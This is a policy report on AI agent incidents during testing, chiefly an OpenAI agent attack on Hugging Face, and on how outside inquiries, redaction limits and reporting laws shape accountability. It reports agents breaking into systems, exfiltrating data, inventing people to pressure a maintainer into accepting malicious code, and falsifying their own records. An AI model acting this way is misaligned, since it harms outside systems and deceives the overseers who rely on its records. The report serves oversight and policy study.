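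In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed data leaving through an anonymity network on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

AISI investigated a failure in a test it had designed, with safeguards it had chosen. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, and it admits that it did not reconsider that risk quickly enough as models improved. Some prompts also misled agents into believing that the challenge had no permitted solution, although other agents misbehaved with correct instructions. AISI intends to have METR review the incident, but had not settled the scope of that review when it published its report.

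### The METR and Redwood inquiry

On 29 July OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research agreed on seven questions about the Hugging Face attack: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the hacking test contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last one. The three investigators planned to spend two days on site. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

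| Term | What it meant for the findings |
|---|---|
| Period from 26 June to 13 July | No inquiry into the first message board in May or the break-in to OpenAI's research cluster on 19 July |
| Seven agreed questions | Nothing on causes in training, safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned corrections |
| Six days on site | AI agents had to do most of the reading |
| No access to the main model | No reruns to test an explanation |
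| Data on request | Investigators could ask for records but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves |
| OpenAI's right to redact | At most 30 word-for-word excerpts from the agents' chains of thought |

The period was the most restrictive term. It covered 18 of the 70 days between the first note on the package server and OpenAI's discovery that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Almost all the transcripts came from the last seven of those 18 days. OpenAI said it chose 26 June as the start because agents first gained administrator access to the package server that day, but checking this claim was also out of scope.

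Critics argue that no other industry would call such an inquiry independent. OpenAI chose the dates, had to approve the questions, supplied the evidence and could remove text. It could take public credit for allowing an investigation and, if it disliked the result, decline to invite the same people after the next incident. Some critics also object that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had run some of the agents in the attack, did much of the analysis.

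Politicians have raised similar concerns. Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, accused OpenAI of having "redacted many important details" about the incident, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*. Another letter to the company, published by Capitol Releases, asked whether it had restricted the information available to METR and Redwood's inquiry. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report notes it. Hawley could still be right, because a detail that doesn't affect any of the seven answers might be important to a senator asking why the tests continued.

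Money seems a smaller problem than access. METR took no payment for the inquiry and used the roughly $400,000 in computing credits to analyse the incident. It says it is funded by donations, though AI companies have also given it model access and credits for other work. A larger donation could replace the credits, but METR could not buy OpenAI's transcripts anywhere.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge this dependence, writing that METR needs good working relationships with companies and doesn't want to discourage them from voluntarily sharing information about incidents. They knew a harsh report might make developers less willing to invite outsiders, and they say this affected some drafting, editing and redaction decisions. They stand by their substantive conclusions and regard the inquiry as a strong precedent.

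This is a reasonable argument for accepting limited terms, since the alternative in July was probably no outside inquiry. But readers can't tell which passages the authors would have written differently. The precedent can also limit later investigators, because the next developer can offer six days and seven questions and point out that METR accepted the same.

The investigators don't appear to have shielded OpenAI. They contradicted its account of why the agents attacked, and they reported that agents had falsified some of their records. OpenAI also responded to criticism of its first dataset by providing a much better one. The inquiry is best described as an independent analysis within limits that OpenAI controlled. Its account of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July deserves a good deal of trust, but the inquiry can't support any conclusion about OpenAI's management or training.

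### What employees can tell investigators

Outside investigators also depend on what staff feel free to tell them. Wijk and colleagues spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and found them forthcoming.

Two months later, on 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It also says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this. Korbak said the stated problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that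 the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. Even if OpenAI is right, other employees may now be more cautious with investigators, particularly if they aren't sure what they may share. Existing law gives them little help. California's SB 53 protects safety staff who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with the power to act, but it doesn't cover reports to private evaluators such as METR. A developer that invites outside investigators should therefore put in writing what its staff may tell them.

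### Wider access and more redaction

Anthropic has done this in its agreement with METR, announced in September, for an inquiry into its four incidents. Employees may share confidential information, and METR can read transcripts from outside the incident period. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December, so nobody can yet compare them with those of the OpenAI inquiry.

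In October Anthropic went further and began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's for its wider risk assessments. It is also in early talks with Hugging Face about a similar role. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

More access doesn't necessarily mean that the public learns more. METR's recent work on Anthropic shows why:

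- Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report, under earlier terms. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or stopped its publication, but it redacted nothing.
- METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much greater access. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help rival developers.

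A count of redactions is a poor measure of independence, because the review with no redactions was the one whose investigators had seen the least. Whether the investigators' conclusions depend on evidence that readers can't see is more useful to know. In the later assessment, METR had the right to disclose this and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still have to take METR's word for what the missing evidence shows, but they know where they are doing so.

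A developer could reasonably withhold details of how it trains its models, or of a weakness that attackers could still use. But it could also call something a trade secret because it is embarrassing. At present the company under investigation decides what to withhold, though Wijk and colleagues did negotiate over the wording with OpenAI. It would be better if someone both sides trust read the disputed passages and ruled on them.

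### A public investigator

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency, has investigated air crashes in the United States for decades. After a crash, the operator must notify the NTSB immediately and preserve the wreckage and flight recorders until the board takes custody of them. The board can issue subpoenas. It asks the airline and the manufacturer to contribute technical experts, because they know the aircraft best, but keeps their lawyers and insurers out of the investigation. The board's members then decide the probable cause. Claimants can't use the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which gives companies less reason to resist its conclusions. The board also makes recommendations, which it leaves to regulators to enforce.

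US law bars the NTSB from releasing cockpit voice recordings, but the agency publishes the parts of the transcript it considers relevant to the accident. The same approach could be useful for agents' chains of thought, which a developer may want to keep private for fear that competitors could learn from them. The investigator would choose the relevant excerpts. In the Hugging Face inquiry, however, OpenAI set the limit of 30 excerpts, although the investigators' private report to the company had quoted more than 100.

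No US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate an AI incident this way. Arnold and Llerena, two policy experts quoted by Common Dreams, want Congress to create a federal body that could compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and work with groups such as METR. They concede that the Hugging Face attack was less severe than a plane crash, but expect more incidents and worse ones.

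Such a body could have pursued the open questions about OpenAI's management by interviewing the on-call staff who advised on 27 June that the test did not have to stop, and by asking who approved the restart on 7 July. It would also have less reason to worry about being invited back. METR has to consider how each report will affect the next company's willingness to cooperate, whereas an airline can't refuse an NTSB investigation because it disliked the last report.

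Copying the aviation model would still be difficult. Few people outside the developers know how to investigate these systems, and the work takes a lot of computing power. On their last visit, Wijk and colleagues could process up to 400 million tokens a minute using OpenAI's own model. A public body would have to buy that capacity or have the power to demand it, and ideally would use another company's model.

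Investigations can also be too slow. The NTSB often takes a year or more to finish a major one, and by then a developer may have replaced the model. The board partly solves this by publishing preliminary facts within weeks, as it did after a Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin. To preserve an AI model, a public investigator could also require the company to keep the weights and run agreed tests on them in a sealed environment.

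Congress can also investigate, though it has no permanent team for this work. Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions, due by 1 October, and Senator Richard Blumenthal sent a separate letter, according to midian182's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. Hawley's subcommittee also held a hearing on 30 September, where METR's president gave evidence, published as *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026). The senators turned to METR for the technical facts, which it had seen with OpenAI's permission.

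### What developers have to report

A public investigator can start only after learning of an incident. Developers already have some legal duties to report incidents, but most require a short notice rather than an explanation.

The EU goes furthest in requiring developers to report failures. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents and possible corrections without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets out how to do so. The developer sends an initial report within days, updates it while the incident continues, and files a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The developer must include a root-cause analysis covering the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed.

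The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job. Their providers will have to investigate serious incidents and inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. OpenAI's July rebuild, which wiped the agents' message board, shows why such a rule is useful. But these duties depend on requirements that the EU has postponed until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

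| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Deadline for the first report | Root-cause analysis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code, general-purpose models | In force since August 2025 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for a serious cyber breach | Yes, under the code |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Postponed | Up to 15 days; sooner for deaths or damage to critical infrastructure | The provider must investigate |
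| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | No |
| US crash reporting for driverless cars | In force, last amended in June 2025 | 5 days for serious crashes; monthly for many others | No |

Shorter deadlines would have made little difference to the Hugging Face disclosure. These deadlines all run from when the company learns of the incident, and OpenAI recognised its agents' role on 20 July. A five-day deadline would have fallen on 25 July and California's 15-day deadline on 4 August, but OpenAI went public on 21 July. The delay came earlier, in the weeks when it failed to notice what its agents were doing. A duty to explain the causes might have achieved more, because OpenAI still hasn't said why the on-call staff let the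 test continue.

Some of these rules might not have applied anyway. The EU's Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Most of the agents in the attack ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release, though a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. OpenAI has used the EU's reporting process at least once, for its agents' activity on the German wiki, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*.

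California's law requires a loss of control to be reported only if it causes death or injury, and deception only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law defines catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face probably met neither condition. Whitford (2026), in *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response*, says the gap facing American lawmakers is serious incidents in testing and training that don't threaten an imminent catastrophe.

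The rules for driverless cars avoid the problem by requiring a company to report a serious crash if the driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, whoever was at fault. Nobody has to decide first whether the software caused the crash or how bad the next one might be. A similar rule for AI could cover any case in which an agent enters an outside system without permission. It would have applied to the attack on Hugging Face, all four of Anthropic's incidents and many of the smaller intrusions that OpenAI found later.

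The US has no such federal law, but the government has begun to demand reports. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice version of the form failed to load. The White House's AI task force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put a senior defence official in charge of designing a process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Federal agencies also published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents.

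Members of Congress proposed two bills within days of OpenAI's disclosure in July, Reuters (2026) reported. One would let federal authorities halt AI models. The other, from a bipartisan group of six House members, would require accredited outsiders to audit the security of the most powerful models. An auditor might have spotted in advance that thousands of supposedly separate agents shared one server. An investigator would need the right to question staff to find out why they kept the test running after an alert.
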